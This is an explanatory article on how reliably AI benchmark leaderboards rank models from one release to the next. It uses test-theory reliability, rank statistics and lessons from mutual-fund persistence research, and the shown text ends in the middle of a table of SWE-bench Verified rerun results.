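# Skill and luck in AI leaderboard rankings: how far the order of models holds from one benchmark release to the next

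## What a leaderboard rank is made of

A benchmark is a set of tasks, such as exam questions, programming problems or errands on a website, with a rule for marking the answers. Benchmarks may compare answers with a key, run the submitted code, or use human voters or a second AI model as judges. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. A leaderboard lists models in order of score, and a model's place in that order is its rank. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) note in *SOTA or Luck?* that organizations use these ranks to choose models, researchers use them to claim records, and funding bodies use them to judge progress.

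Benchmarks also change when their makers correct faulty questions, drop tasks that have leaked into training data, or write a harder set once most models pass the old one. They publish the result as a new release, a fixed version of the tasks and the marking rule. The order of models usually shifts somewhat from one release to the next. A model that led the old table may come fourth in the new one, perhaps because the old tasks happened to suit it, or perhaps because the new tasks require different abilities. Telling these explanations apart takes a little theory, most of which psychologists worked out in the early twentieth century for exams and intelligence tests, where luck also affects scores.

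### The score as a sum

Classical test theory, the psychologists' name for this body of work, rests on one line:

X = T + E

An observed score X is the sum of a true score T, which cannot be observed directly, and noise E. *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* (van der Ark, Emons and colleagues, 2026) defines a person's true score as the expected score over repeated sittings of the test under identical circumstances, and noise as the difference between any one result and that value. For AI models the repetition has to cover the tasks as well, so the true score here is the average a model would get over endlessly many tasks and runs of the same kind. "Skill" means differences in true score between models, with no larger claim about intelligence.

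Over many repetitions the noise averages to zero, and it has no correlation with T, so the variances add: var(X) = var(T) + var(E). (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean; the standard deviation is its square root.)

In a hypothetical leaderboard, the models' true scores average 75%, with a standard deviation of 2 points and therefore a variance of 4 square points. The test has 500 pass/fail tasks. For a model with a 75% chance of passing a randomly picked task, the result on one task has variance 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The average of 500 independent results has variance 0.1875 / 500 = 0.000375, or 3.75 square points, which gives a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Even with 500 tasks, the noise in one model's score is about as large as the spread of skill across the models.

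All the models face the same 500 tasks, though, which makes the ranking a good deal more reliable. If the makers happened to pick tasks that are equally hard for every model, all the scores drop and the ranks stay the same. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for leaderboards of AI agents, and notes that the effect of a task that suits one model better than another does not cancel out. If the invented models share half of their noise variance, 1.875 square points move all the scores together, and only the other 1.875, which are separate for each model, can change the order.

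### Where the variation comes from

Task-sampling noise arises because a benchmark includes only some of the tasks it could have included. A different sample from the same source would suit some models better and others worse. Run-to-run noise arises because a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same model can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much of the variance in a model's score comes from differences between runs and how much from the choice of problems. They gave 16 models 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a programming-exercise website that grades submissions automatically, using two wordings of the prompt and five runs of each. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. For the median model, differences between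 runs accounted for roughly a quarter of the variance of a single-run score, and the choice of problems for the rest. Unlimited reruns would therefore narrow that model's error bars by only 14%, and those of the most erratic model by 23%. The models ran at a low temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is), and repetition would help more at a higher one.

Repeated runs probably help rankings more than those percentages suggest, because models share some of their luck with the tasks, but each has its own luck with random word choices. If a quarter of the 3.75 square points of noise on the invented leaderboard, about 0.94, came from differences between runs, all of it would be part of the 1.875 that can change the order. Rerunning every task many times would then remove about half of the noise that affects the ranking.

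Grading noise comes from the marking, and even LeetCode's judge is not exact. Zhou and colleagues point out that its hidden tests can let a wrong program through, and that identical code can be judged "too slow" in one submission but not in another. About 7% of their runs received that verdict. AI judges add another problem, because one judge may like a system's answers more than another does. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) gives that preference its own term in the score model and shows that adding judges shrinks it but adding tasks does not. Kishore's *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) simulates three AI models marking 120 short texts under four wordings of the same instructions. A single judge with a single wording agreed with itself very well over five runs (0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the comparable figure was only 0.74 once the other judges and wordings counted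 as equally acceptable.

A version effect is a change in rank caused by a change in the benchmark, rather than by skill or luck. If a new release swaps short puzzles for day-long projects, a model that was good at puzzles drops, and it would drop again on every rerun. A version effect can also occur when the tasks stay the same, because a release may come with a new scaffold, the software that gives an AI agent's model its tools and turns its output into actions. Hardy and colleagues estimated how well two scaffolds agree on the order of the same models over the same tasks. Their estimates ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another.

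Tuning to the test fits none of these categories. A model can be trained on public benchmarks by design or by accident. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) lists test items, close paraphrases and familiar formats in the training data as threats to what a score means, since the model may recognise a question that the tester wanted it to work out. The effect on X = T + E depends on what the model has learned. Practice with a benchmark's format raises the score on every task of that kind, so it raises T. Memorised answers raise the score only on the leaked tasks, and that gain lasts until the makers replace those tasks. Both gains persist across reruns, but neither is the skill that the makers set out to measure.

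Consistency checks will not find a bias that the judges share. Kishore built a preference for long answers into the simulated judges, and it inflated the apparent signal. Every agreement check missed the preference, and only a direct test for length detected it.

### Reliability

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

R = var(T) / var(X) = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

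R runs from 0, where the table is all luck, to 1, where it has no noise. For ranks, the formula includes only the noise that can change the order. The invented leaderboard therefore has R = 4 / (4 + 1.875) = 0.68, which means roughly a third of the variation in its table is luck.

R is also the expected correlation between scores on two equivalent releases. Suppose the makers publish a second release with the same number of tasks, drawn from the same source and marked the same way. Each model's two scores are T + E₁ and T + E₂. The noise terms are independent, so the scores share only T and their covariance is var(T). Dividing by the variance of the scores gives a correlation of var(T) / var(X), which is R. On the invented leaderboard, the scores on two equivalent releases should therefore correlate at about 0.68.

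Because T is out of sight, this is also how people estimate reliability in practice: they get two sets of scores for the same models and correlate them. *Kelley’s Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes* lists the usual ways to get the two sets, which are random halves of one test, the same test at two times, or two parallel forms. They do not all catch the same noise. A rerun of the same 500 tasks repeats whatever luck the models had with those tasks, so the correlation comes out too high as a guide to the next release. (Halves have the opposite trouble. Each is a shorter and noisier test than the whole, and the estimate needs a correction for length.)

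Reliability also depends on what the table is meant to rank. Across 22 agent benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found reliability between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairings of a model with a scaffold. For the underlying models, treating the scaffold as something that could have been different, they found reliability between 0.15 and 0.84. They used a generalizability coefficient, which is related to R but lets the analyst decide which differences count as noise. A buyer who will use the exact system on the leaderboard can trust those tables much more than a buyer who wants the model for their own system.

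More tasks mean less noise, and a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 gives the exchange rate. If a test has reliability R and its makers lengthen it n times, the new reliability is

Rₙ = nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

This follows from the definition, because the noise variance falls by a factor of n and the true variance stays the same. Increasing the number of tasks from 500 to 2,000 raises the invented leaderboard's reliability from 0.68 to about 0.90, and cutting it to 250 lowers the reliability to 0.52. Returns diminish quickly, so a reliability of 0.95 would take nearly 4,500 tasks.

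Textbooks often state that the Spearman-Brown formula requires the parts of a test to be parallel, with identical true scores and error variances. Real tasks rarely meet this condition. Ellis (2023), in *The Spearman-Brown Formula and Reliabilities of Random Test Forms*, proved that for long tests it is enough to draw the tasks at random from a large pool, even if they require many different abilities. The paper's simulations show that for short tests that mix abilities, the formula can overestimate how reliable the lengthened test will be.

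The formula also covers only the noise that averages out as tasks are added. Adding tasks doesn't reduce a judge's bias toward one system or the effect of how well a model fits its scaffold. Hardy and colleagues calculated that when there were too few scaffolds, adding infinitely many tasks of the same sort would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. A benchmark may also hold fewer independent tasks than its makers count. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models, and found that answers to some questions were more closely correlated than the models' general ability could explain. Five hundred tasks that overlap in this way give less information than 500 independent ones, so the noise figure of 3.75 would be too low for them.

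### Pulling a high score back

A model with an observed score of 79% on the invented leaderboard is 4 points above the average. Some of those 4 points are probably skill and some are luck, and the luck won't carry over to the next release. The leaders therefore tend to fall back towards the average even if no model gets worse, which is called regression to the mean. Schmukle (2025) explains in *Unbiased Confidence Intervals for Psychological Testing* why this is unavoidable. An observed score includes its own noise, so the two must correlate, at √(1 − R), which is 0.56 on the invented leaderboard. High scorers will therefore have had good luck more often than not.

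The best guess at the true score therefore shrinks the observed one towards the group average:

estimated true score = average + R × (observed score − average)

For the 79% model, the guess is 75 + 0.68 × 4, or about 77.7%. The guess has a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so a 95% range runs from about 75.5% to 79.9%. The weight on the observed score equals the reliability. This holds outside psychology too, and *The Geometry of Informativeness* (2026) proves it for trials that estimate a treatment's effect at many sites.

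Van der Ark and colleagues accept that shrinkage gives the most accurate linear estimate on average, but show that it does worse than the raw score for people whose true scores are extreme. On a leaderboard, those are the models people most want to know about. A model with a true score of 81% would get an estimate of about 79.1% on average, nearly two points too low. The estimate also depends on which other models are on the board, because scores shrink towards the board's average. Somebody therefore has to decide whether to group a new model with last month's leaders or with every model ever submitted.

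Shrinkage also doesn't change the order if every score has the same noise. It pulls all the scores toward their mean by the same factor, so the gaps narrow but the ranks stay the same. It helps a reader judge how far ahead the leader is, since raw scores tend to overstate the lead. For first place, Xu and colleagues call this overstatement the winner's curse. Testing whether the leader is really ahead of the runner-up requires a different method.

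### How much of the order comes back

Two statistics measure how well a pair of rankings agree. Kendall's tau is the number of model pairs that stand in the same order in both rankings, minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho is based on how far each model moves and equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Both statistics equal 1 for identical orders and average 0 for unrelated ones.

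Suppose five models finish A, B, C, D, E on one release and B, A, C, E, D on the next. Two of the ten pairs have swapped, so tau is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6. Four models have each moved one place, so rho is 1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × 24) = 0.8. Because the two measures give different values for the same rankings, a tau from one study should not be compared directly with a rho from another.

Tau has the plainer meaning, because the share of pairs that swap is simply (1 − tau) / 2. If scores follow a normal distribution, reliability predicts it. The link is an equation that *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) traces to Greiner in 1909: tau equals (2/π) × arcsin of the ordinary correlation. Since the expected correlation between two equivalent releases is R,

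share of pairs reversed = 1/2 − arcsin(R) / π

with the arcsine in radians. At R = 0.68 this comes to about 26%. At R = 0.90, after the makers have quadrupled the test, it is about 15%. A table of pure luck would reverse 50%, so the invented leaderboard, with its 500 tasks and two-thirds of its variance due to skill, gets only about halfway from coin-tossing to a fixed order. The 26% is an average over all pairs, of course. Models far apart in true score almost never swap, and close neighbours do it nearly half the time.

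Any single comparison of two releases will vary around these values. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2010) gives the variance of tau for normal data. For 25 models at R = 0.68, the expected tau is 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.11, which means about 78 of the 300 pairs should swap order, give or take 16 or 17. One reshuffled table of 25 models is therefore weak evidence that the benchmark itself has changed.

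The formula does well on one real leaderboard. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) ranks 25 entries, and splitting its tasks in two gave a reliability of 0.98, from which the formula predicts a tau of 0.87. The tau between the public order and the order on a separate set of held-out tasks was also 0.87, though a match this close must be partly luck. Single attempts on the benchmark were quite noisy, with only 79% giving the same verdict in all three runs, but averaging over the runs removed most of that noise.

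### Wide fields and close ones

One test may have a reliability of 0.98 and another 0.68 because the first is a much better test or because the models it ranks differ more. The numerator of R is the variance of the models' true scores, which doesn't depend on how carefully anyone wrote the tasks. The table below keeps the invented test the same, with 1.875 square points of noise at 500 tasks, and changes only how far apart the models are.

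| Standard deviation of true scores | Reliability with 500 tasks | Pairs reversed in the next release | Tasks needed for reliability of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.90 | 15% | about 530 |
| 2 points | 0.68 | 26% | about 2,100 |
| 1 point | 0.35 | 39% | about 8,400 |
| 0.5 points | 0.12 | 46% | about 34,000 |

Halving the spread of the field does as much harm as throwing away three quarters of the tasks.

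Personnel psychologists had the same problem when they measured how well supervisors agree about employees, because firms had hired selectively and the people left to rate were alike. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* corrects for it with a formula that goes back to Kelley and Otis, R = 1 − u²(1 − r). Here R is the reliability in the wide group, r is the reliability in the narrow group, and u is the standard deviation of observed scores in the narrow group divided by that in the wide group.

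*Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* gives the method for getting from the third row of the table to the first in the invented case. The spread of observed scores is 1.7 points in the close group and 4.2 in the wide one, so their ratio, u, is 0.40. With that ratio, a reliability of 0.35 among the close models corresponds to 0.90 for the whole field.

Both figures are correct for the same 500 tasks. A leaderboard that lists small old models next to the newest large ones can sort the two groups almost without error and still be almost useless for choosing among the top five. In the LeetCode experiment, which used real models, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their table at the 95% level, and for every model but one the range of plausible ranks covered two to four places. Removing the weak entries at the bottom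 can also make a leaderboard less reliable, even if every task and score stays the same.

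## Mutual funds: how finance tests whether last year's winners are skilled

Finance researchers have spent decades studying mutual funds, which are much more closely matched than the models on most leaderboards. A mutual fund pools money from many investors, and in an actively managed fund, a manager picks stocks in the hope of beating the market. With thousands of funds, some managers will beat it for years by chance, so investors want to know whether a high rank one year predicts a high rank the next.

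Researchers usually score a fund by its alpha, which is its average return minus the return of a mix of passive portfolios, such as the whole stock market, that carries the same kinds of risk. The alpha estimated from a fund's history is its observed score, and its true alpha is its true score. Net alpha uses the return investors receive after costs, and gross alpha adds the fund's fees back. A manager with a true net alpha of zero therefore has just enough skill to cover the fund's costs.

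### The repeat-winner table

The simplest test needs two periods and a median. Rank the funds by return in year 1 and call the top half winners and the bottom half losers. Do the same in year 2, then count how many funds fall into each combination. Here is an invented result for 40 funds:

| | Winner in year 2 | Loser in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner in year 1 | 13 | 7 |
| Loser in year 1 | 7 | 13 |

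A year-1 winner has odds of 13 to 7 of winning again, and a year-1 loser has odds of 7 to 13 of becoming a winner. The ratio of these odds is (13 × 13) / (7 × 7) = 3.45. An odds ratio of 1 would mean that year-1 results did not help predict year-2 results.

Researchers can judge whether an odds ratio of 3.45 could be luck by dividing its natural logarithm, 1.24, by the standard error, √(1/13 + 1/7 + 1/7 + 1/13) = 0.66. The result is z = 1.87, just short of the 1.96 they conventionally require. Twice as many funds in the same proportions would give the same odds ratio but a z of 2.6.

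The table also gives an estimate of the reliability, R. If returns follow a normal distribution, the expected share of funds that stay on the same side of the median in both years is 1/2 + arcsin(R) / π, which is one minus the expected share of reversed pairs. Here 26 of 40 funds, or 65%, did so, which corresponds to an R of about 0.45. So a fairly strong correlation between years can still fail the test when there are only 40 funds.

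The method has other weaknesses. It treats a fund one place above the median the same as the best fund in the country. It leaves out funds that closed between the two periods, which are mostly losers. And z assumes 40 independent results, but funds that hold similar stocks tend to win and lose together. If technology shares do well two years running, every technology fund may be a repeat winner, even if its manager has no skill.

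### Sorting funds into tenths

Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, dealt with most of these problems. He collected monthly returns for 1,892 diversified US stock funds from 1962 to 1993, including the roughly one third that had closed by the end. On 1 January of each year he sorted the funds into tenths by their return over the previous year and formed a hypothetical portfolio from each tenth, with equal money in every fund. This gave him about 30 years of monthly returns for each of the ten portfolios.

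In the year used for ranking, the top tenth of funds beat the bottom tenth by 24 percentage points. The next year, it still beat it by about 8. The gap shrank, as expected from regression to the mean, but 8 points a year is a lot of money and looks like skill.

Carhart then asked what the winning funds had been holding. He fitted this regression to each portfolio's monthly returns:

r = α + b·MKT + s·SMB + h·HML + m·MOM + e

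Here r is the portfolio's return above the interest on Treasury bills, and MKT is the whole market's return above the same interest. SMB is the return on small companies' stocks minus the return on big companies' stocks. HML is the return on stocks priced low relative to the company's accounting value minus the return on stocks priced high relative to it. MOM is the return on last year's best-performing stocks minus the return on the worst, and e is noise. The coefficients b, s, h and m measure how much the portfolio's return moves with each of the four factors, and α is the average return that the factors don't explain.

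With only the market in the regression, the top tenth of funds had an alpha of 2.6% a year and the bottom tenth −5.4%. Carhart attributed 4.6 points of that 8-point gap to the size, value and momentum terms, 0.7 to fund fees and 1 to trading costs. Almost all of the unexplained gap was between the worst tenth and the second-worst. The gap between the top tenth and the second-worst tenth was 5.4 points, and he could explain all but 0.1 of it.

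Momentum was the largest single reason that last year's top funds did well again. Stocks that did well over the past year tend to keep doing well for a while, so a fund that holds many of them ranks high this year and tends to benefit again next year. This might still be skill if managers sought such stocks out, but Carhart concluded that they mostly held them by accident, because funds whose returns consistently tracked momentum did no better after costs than funds whose returns ran against it. Fees also mattered, since a fund that charges more than its rivals starts every year behind. He estimated that an extra percentage point in fees lowered the annual abnormal return by about 1.5 points.

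Most funds' ranks were close to random from one year to the next. Carhart sorted funds into tenths each year by their returns before fees. More than 80% of the top tenth had left it a year later, compared with the 90% expected by chance, and many of these funds fell to the bottom.

He also found that funds with high past alphas had somewhat higher alphas later, but he distrusted the result because he had used the same regression both times. If the regression leaves out something a fund always holds, the omission inflates the fund's alpha in both periods. Kishore's simulated judges that favor long answers have the same defect, and agreement between two measurements can't reveal it in either case.

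The 8-point gap shrank after Carhart's period. Choi and Zhao (2020), in *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?*, repeated the sort on that period and found a gap of 0.75 percentage points a month between the top and bottom tenths, close to his 0.67. For 1994 to 2018 the gap was 0.27 points, which chance could easily produce, and the top tenth's alpha in the four-term regression was −0.19% a month. Choi and Zhao attribute part of the decline to lower returns on momentum and especially value stocks, and to past winners holding somewhat less of them.

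This fits Carhart's account quite well. If a fund's rank persists because of the stocks it happens to hold, the persistence depends on those stocks continuing to do well. Still, the result also depends on what the funds are compared with. Mateus, Mateus and Todorovic compared US funds with their own benchmarks and their peers as well as with Carhart's model, and found winners that persisted 36 months ahead under several versions of the repeat-winner table.

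### Simulating a world of pure luck

Persistence tests have a flaw of their own, according to Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*. One year's return is mostly noise, so a sort on it scatters the skilled managers across all ten groups, and the test may find little persistence even if skill exists. The alternative is to use each fund's whole history and ask how many stars pure luck would produce. The procedure is a bootstrap:

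1. Fit the factor regression to each fund's history and record its alpha and its t-statistic, which is the alpha divided by its standard error.
2. Subtract each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns. The fund keeps its own volatility and its own bad months, but its true alpha is now exactly zero.
3. Redraw months with replacement to make a new history, and fit the regression again.
4. Record the spread of results across all funds, for instance the best t-statistic and the one at the 95th percentile.
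5. Repeat thousands of times and compare the real spread with the simulated ones.

The t-statistic is the safer measure, because a volatile fund or one with a short record can easily get an extreme alpha by chance.

Kosowski, Timmermann and colleagues ran this test in *Can Mutual Fund "Stars" Really Pick Stocks?* (2005 working paper; *Journal of Finance*, 2006). They used 1,788 US stock funds with at least five years of returns between 1975 and 2002. By luck alone, nine funds should have had an alpha above 10% a year after costs, but 29 did. The researchers concluded that a sizable minority of managers could pick stocks well enough to more than cover their costs, mainly in growth funds and more clearly before 1990 than after.

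Fama and French studied 3,156 funds from January 1984 to September 2006 and came to a gloomier view. Their t-statistics, from a regression without the momentum term, compare with 10,000 simulated histories as follows:

| Percentile of funds | Luck only (average) | Real funds, after fees | Real funds, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| 50th | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
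| 95th | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After fees, nearly the whole distribution of actual fund performance lies below the one luck would produce if every manager had just enough skill to cover costs. Only about the top 3% of funds match it, and they also fall below it once the model includes momentum. About 30% of funds had positive estimated alphas after fees, but Fama and French judged most of these to be lucky. Before fees, both tails of the distribution are wider than luck alone would produce, so some managers add value and others destroy it.

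They then asked how much skill would produce tails that wide. They gave each simulated fund a true alpha drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero, and tried different standard deviations until the simulated tails matched the real ones. The best fit was a standard deviation of about 1.25% a year, and values from 0.75% to 1.75% were plausible.

The average standard error of a single fund's alpha was about 3.4% a year. With that error, the reliability formula gives R = 1.25² / (1.25² + 3.4²), or roughly 0.12, which is as low as the reliability of the most closely matched field in the table of invented leaderboards. The funds had 112 months of returns on average. By the Spearman-Brown formula, ranking them with a reliability of 0.90 would take about 600 years of returns.

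### Why all the funds must share the same months

The two studies differ in step 3. In their main analysis, Kosowski and colleagues redrew months separately for each fund. Fama and French drew one random set of 273 months and used it for every fund.

This matters because funds share luck that the regression does not remove. If many managers own the same bank and it does well, their alphas rise together. Suppose 1,000 funds all have true alphas of zero. On average 50 of them will have a t-statistic above 1.65 by chance. If their luck is independent, the number will be 50 give or take 7. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, measured an average correlation of 0.08 between the unexplained returns of two funds. With that correlation between every pair, the number is still 50 on average, but now give or take about 31. A real industry with 80 such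 funds would be strong evidence of skill in the independent case and an unremarkable outcome in the correlated one. (Real funds overlap only partly in time, so the truth is somewhere in between.)

Redrawing each fund separately removes the luck that funds share, so the simulations are too much alike. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017), in *New Evidence on Mutual Fund Performance*, also got narrower confidence intervals from separate draws than from joint draws.

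Kosowski and colleagues reported that the real 95th-percentile fund beat its simulated counterpart in more than 99% of runs. Fama and French repeated the test on the same years with joint draws and got 82%. Using their own rules for which funds to include, they got 68%. Part of this second drop occurs because Kosowski and colleagues counted only funds that lasted five years, and funds that last tend to have done well.

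Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found serious faults in both methods, including Fama and French's, which had seemed the better one. They took real fund returns, set the true alphas themselves, resampled the months to create a new history, and deleted some months so that the funds' lifespans matched the real data. They then ran each bootstrap on the result. Since they knew which funds had skill, they could count each method's errors.

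When no funds were skilled, the method of Kosowski and colleagues raised false alarms far too often. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, the actual rate was 8.5% to 23.2%, depending on the percentile tested. Over the full 1984 to 2018 sample, the rate was about 40% at some percentiles, where the threshold allowed 10%.

Fama and French's method had the opposite fault and usually missed skill that was there. Harvey and Liu gave 5% of the funds substantial skill, an alpha equal to 0.75 times the yearly volatility of the fund's unexplained returns. The test detected that any skill existed in at most 15% of cases.

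The cause was short-lived funds, since Fama and French included any fund with at least eight months of returns. A fund that existed for 23 months may have anywhere from 11 to about 42 months of returns in a joint draw. The short draws produce extreme t-statistics, and the long ones don't offset them. The luck-only simulation therefore contains too many extreme top performers, which makes the real top performers look ordinary.

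Harvey and Liu recommend joint draws restricted to funds with at least 60 months of returns. If that would exclude too many funds, they suggest discarding implausible t-statistics during the simulation, which removed about 15 of 2,876 funds per run. Both changes bring the false-alarm rate close to its target and improve detection of skill, but it remains poor. Even when 10% of funds had an alpha as large as their unexplained volatility, the revised test detected skill at most 66% of the time in the five-year samples. Their conclusion from the real data falls between the two earlier ones.

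### Counting the lucky winners

A bootstrap of this kind tests whether any fund has skill, but Barras and colleagues wanted to know how many do. They divided funds into three groups: unskilled funds, with a true net alpha below zero; zero-alpha funds, whose managers just cover their costs; and skilled funds, with a true net alpha above zero. They used the false discovery rate, a method from statistics for running thousands of tests at once when some are expected to succeed by luck.

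The method starts with a p-value for each fund, the probability of an estimated alpha at least as far from zero as the fund's if its true alpha is zero. Zero-alpha funds have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while funds with large true alphas, good or bad, have p-values close to 0. Nearly all the high p-values should therefore belong to zero-alpha funds, and because that group's p-values are evenly spread, counting the high ones gives the size of the whole group.

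In an example from Barras and colleagues, 30% of funds have p-values above 0.6. That interval covers 40% of the range, so the share of zero-alpha funds is 0.30 / 0.40 = 75%. At a 10% significance level, half of the false positives are apparent winners, so 5% of the zero-alpha funds, or 3.75% of all funds, will look like significant winners by luck. If 5.6% of all funds look like significant winners, about two thirds of those are lucky, and the rest, 1.85% of all funds, have skill.

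The method classified 75.4% of 2,076 US funds from 1975 to 2006 as zero-alpha, 24.0% as unskilled and 0.6% as skilled, a share statistically indistinguishable from zero. Using data only up to early 1990, the skilled share was 14.4%. Before fees, the skilled share over the full period was 9.6%, which suggests that most managers who could beat the market worked for companies whose fees took the whole gain.

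The procedure depends on the assumption that the high p-values belong to zero-alpha funds. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, simulated funds with modest alphas and records as short as the real ones, and found that the assumption failed. A true alpha of 2% a year is a lot for an investor, but in a short, noisy record it often gives a high p-value. The method labelled 65% of such funds as zero-alpha, whether their true alpha was positive or negative. At 1% a year, it mislabelled 90%. Adding more funds didn't help, because each fund's record was as noisy as before.

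They also point to an inconsistency in the original results. If 75% of funds have a true alpha of zero after fees of about 1% a year, at least 75% should have a positive alpha before fees, yet the method found only about 10%. Many of the others presumably had positive alphas that were too small for the test to detect.

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2020) replied under the same title, *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance*. With data up to 2018, they reduced the error rate for 2% funds to 32%, which is still high, and they agreed that small samples need care. It is safer to read the 75% as the share of funds whose alphas cannot be distinguished from zero with the available data, and some of those funds may be good. Harvey and Liu (2020) similarly found the methods of the time too weak to detect managers who outperform.

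### What carries over to AI models

A model has a result on each task, just as a fund has a return in each month. A joint draw for a leaderboard picks a random set of tasks and uses every model's results on that same set, so that a hard task is hard for all of them together. The rule is the same as for funds, but breaking it has a different effect.

Kosowski and colleagues counted how many funds passed a fixed threshold, so using separate draws made them too ready to see skill. A leaderboard reader mostly cares about the gap between two models, where shared luck cancels out. On the invented leaderboard, joint draws give that gap a standard deviation of 1.9 points, while separate draws would give 2.7 because they also count the shared half of the noise. A reader who used separate draws would therefore miss real differences between models.

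The problem with short-lived funds should be rarer in AI benchmarks, since most of them give every model every task. It can still arise when some entries have far fewer results than others.

The assumption that nobody has skill carries over much less well. For funds, there are good reasons to start from it. Fama and French point out that, before costs, active investors as a group can gain only at one another's expense, because they and the passive investors together own the whole market. In a theory by the economists Jonathan Berk and Richard Green, investors put money into good funds until the funds' size cancels their advantage, leaving every fund with a net alpha of zero.

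Neither argument applies to benchmarks. A model that solves more problems does not take them from another model, and using it more does not make it worse at them. Models differ in size, training data and the computing power used to train them, so their true scores are already expected to differ, and a test that rejects equality across a whole leaderboard only confirms this.

It may be reasonable to start by assuming that two neighbours near the top, or two versions of the same model, have equal true scores. For the table as a whole, Fama and French's second simulation is more useful because it estimates how far apart the true scores are, and that estimate can be used directly in the reliability formula. The false-discovery method could in principle estimate how many of the apparent gaps between neighbours are real, but small real gaps would again look like ties.

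Funds also last much longer than AI models. The average fund in Carhart's sample was 18 years old and was ranked against many of the same funds every January. AI companies replace their models within months, so two releases of a benchmark a year apart may have only a handful of models in common. In a repeat-winner table of 20 models with the invented leaderboard's reliability of 0.68, about 15 would on average stay on their side of the median, and z would be around 2. With 10 models and the same proportions, z would be about 1.5.

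The models that appear in both releases are rarely a random sample. Carhart found that the worse a fund had performed, the more likely it was to disappear, and weak models probably drop off leaderboards in the same way. The remaining models then differ less in skill, which lowers the correlation between releases.

Model testers can rerun old tasks as often as their budget allows, whereas finance researchers cannot rerun a past year with the same manager to see how much of the result was luck. Testers can also give last year's model this year's tasks, if its maker still offers it. An unchanged model keeps its abilities, while a fund may change its manager or grow too large for its strategy.

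The winning funds in Carhart's study kept winning for a year mainly because they still held the same stocks, and the worst funds kept losing partly because they charged the same high fees. A model can also hold its place for reasons other than skill, such as leaked questions that the new release keeps or a judge that prefers its style. A model whose answers are in a format that the grading program cannot read will fail again on the next release, however good the answers are. These effects all raise the correlation between releases, which a reader would take as a sign that the rankings are reliable.

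Carhart avoided the problem by measuring the funds' incidental advantages and subtracting them. The same method works on a leaderboard for any advantage a tester can measure, such as the length of the answers. It depended on Carhart knowing about momentum, which two other economists had described only four years earlier.

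## SWE-bench Verified: running and grading the same agents again

Testers have rerun the same agents most thoroughly on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects.

Each task begins with an issue, a bug report or request posted on the code-hosting site GitHub. An AI agent receives the issue and the project's code, and submits a patch, which is a set of changes meant to solve the problem. The project's developers have already fixed the problem themselves, and their fix is called the reference patch. The grading program applies the agent's patch and runs tests, small programs that check how the code behaves. The tests that failed until the developers' fix must now pass, and those that passed all along must still pass.

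OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after 93 software developers screened an older and larger collection for vague issues and unfair tests. The research group Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark independently, estimates on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that 5% to 10% of the tasks are still faulty.

An entry on the leaderboard is a model plus its scaffold, usually with one attempt per task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, analysed the 134 entries on the public board in July 2026. One model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, appeared with nine scaffolds and solved anywhere from 168 to 317 tasks, a range of 29.8 points. The whole top thirty spans only 8.8 points. They also estimated reliability from how well the tasks agree with one another, and got 0.994 for all 134 entries but 0.475 for the top ten. By the formula for reversed pairs, a fresh set of 500 similar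 tasks would swap about 3% of pairs on the full board and about a third of pairs in the top ten. (The formula assumes normally distributed scores, which is a stretch for a top ten.)

### Ten runs of every agent

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how rerunning an agent changes its score. They built six agents by combining three freely downloadable models with two scaffolds. The models were Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding; and the larger Devstral-2. The scaffolds were nano-agent, their own minimal program, and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE's makers had used in its training. They ran each agent at the temperature its makers recommend and again at temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most likely next word. Each agent ran the 500 tasks ten times at each temperature, for 60,000 attempts in total.

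The table gives the average score over ten runs, in percent, and the standard deviation between runs, in points.

| Model | Temperature | With nano-agent | With R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 23.9 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4 ± 1.2 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
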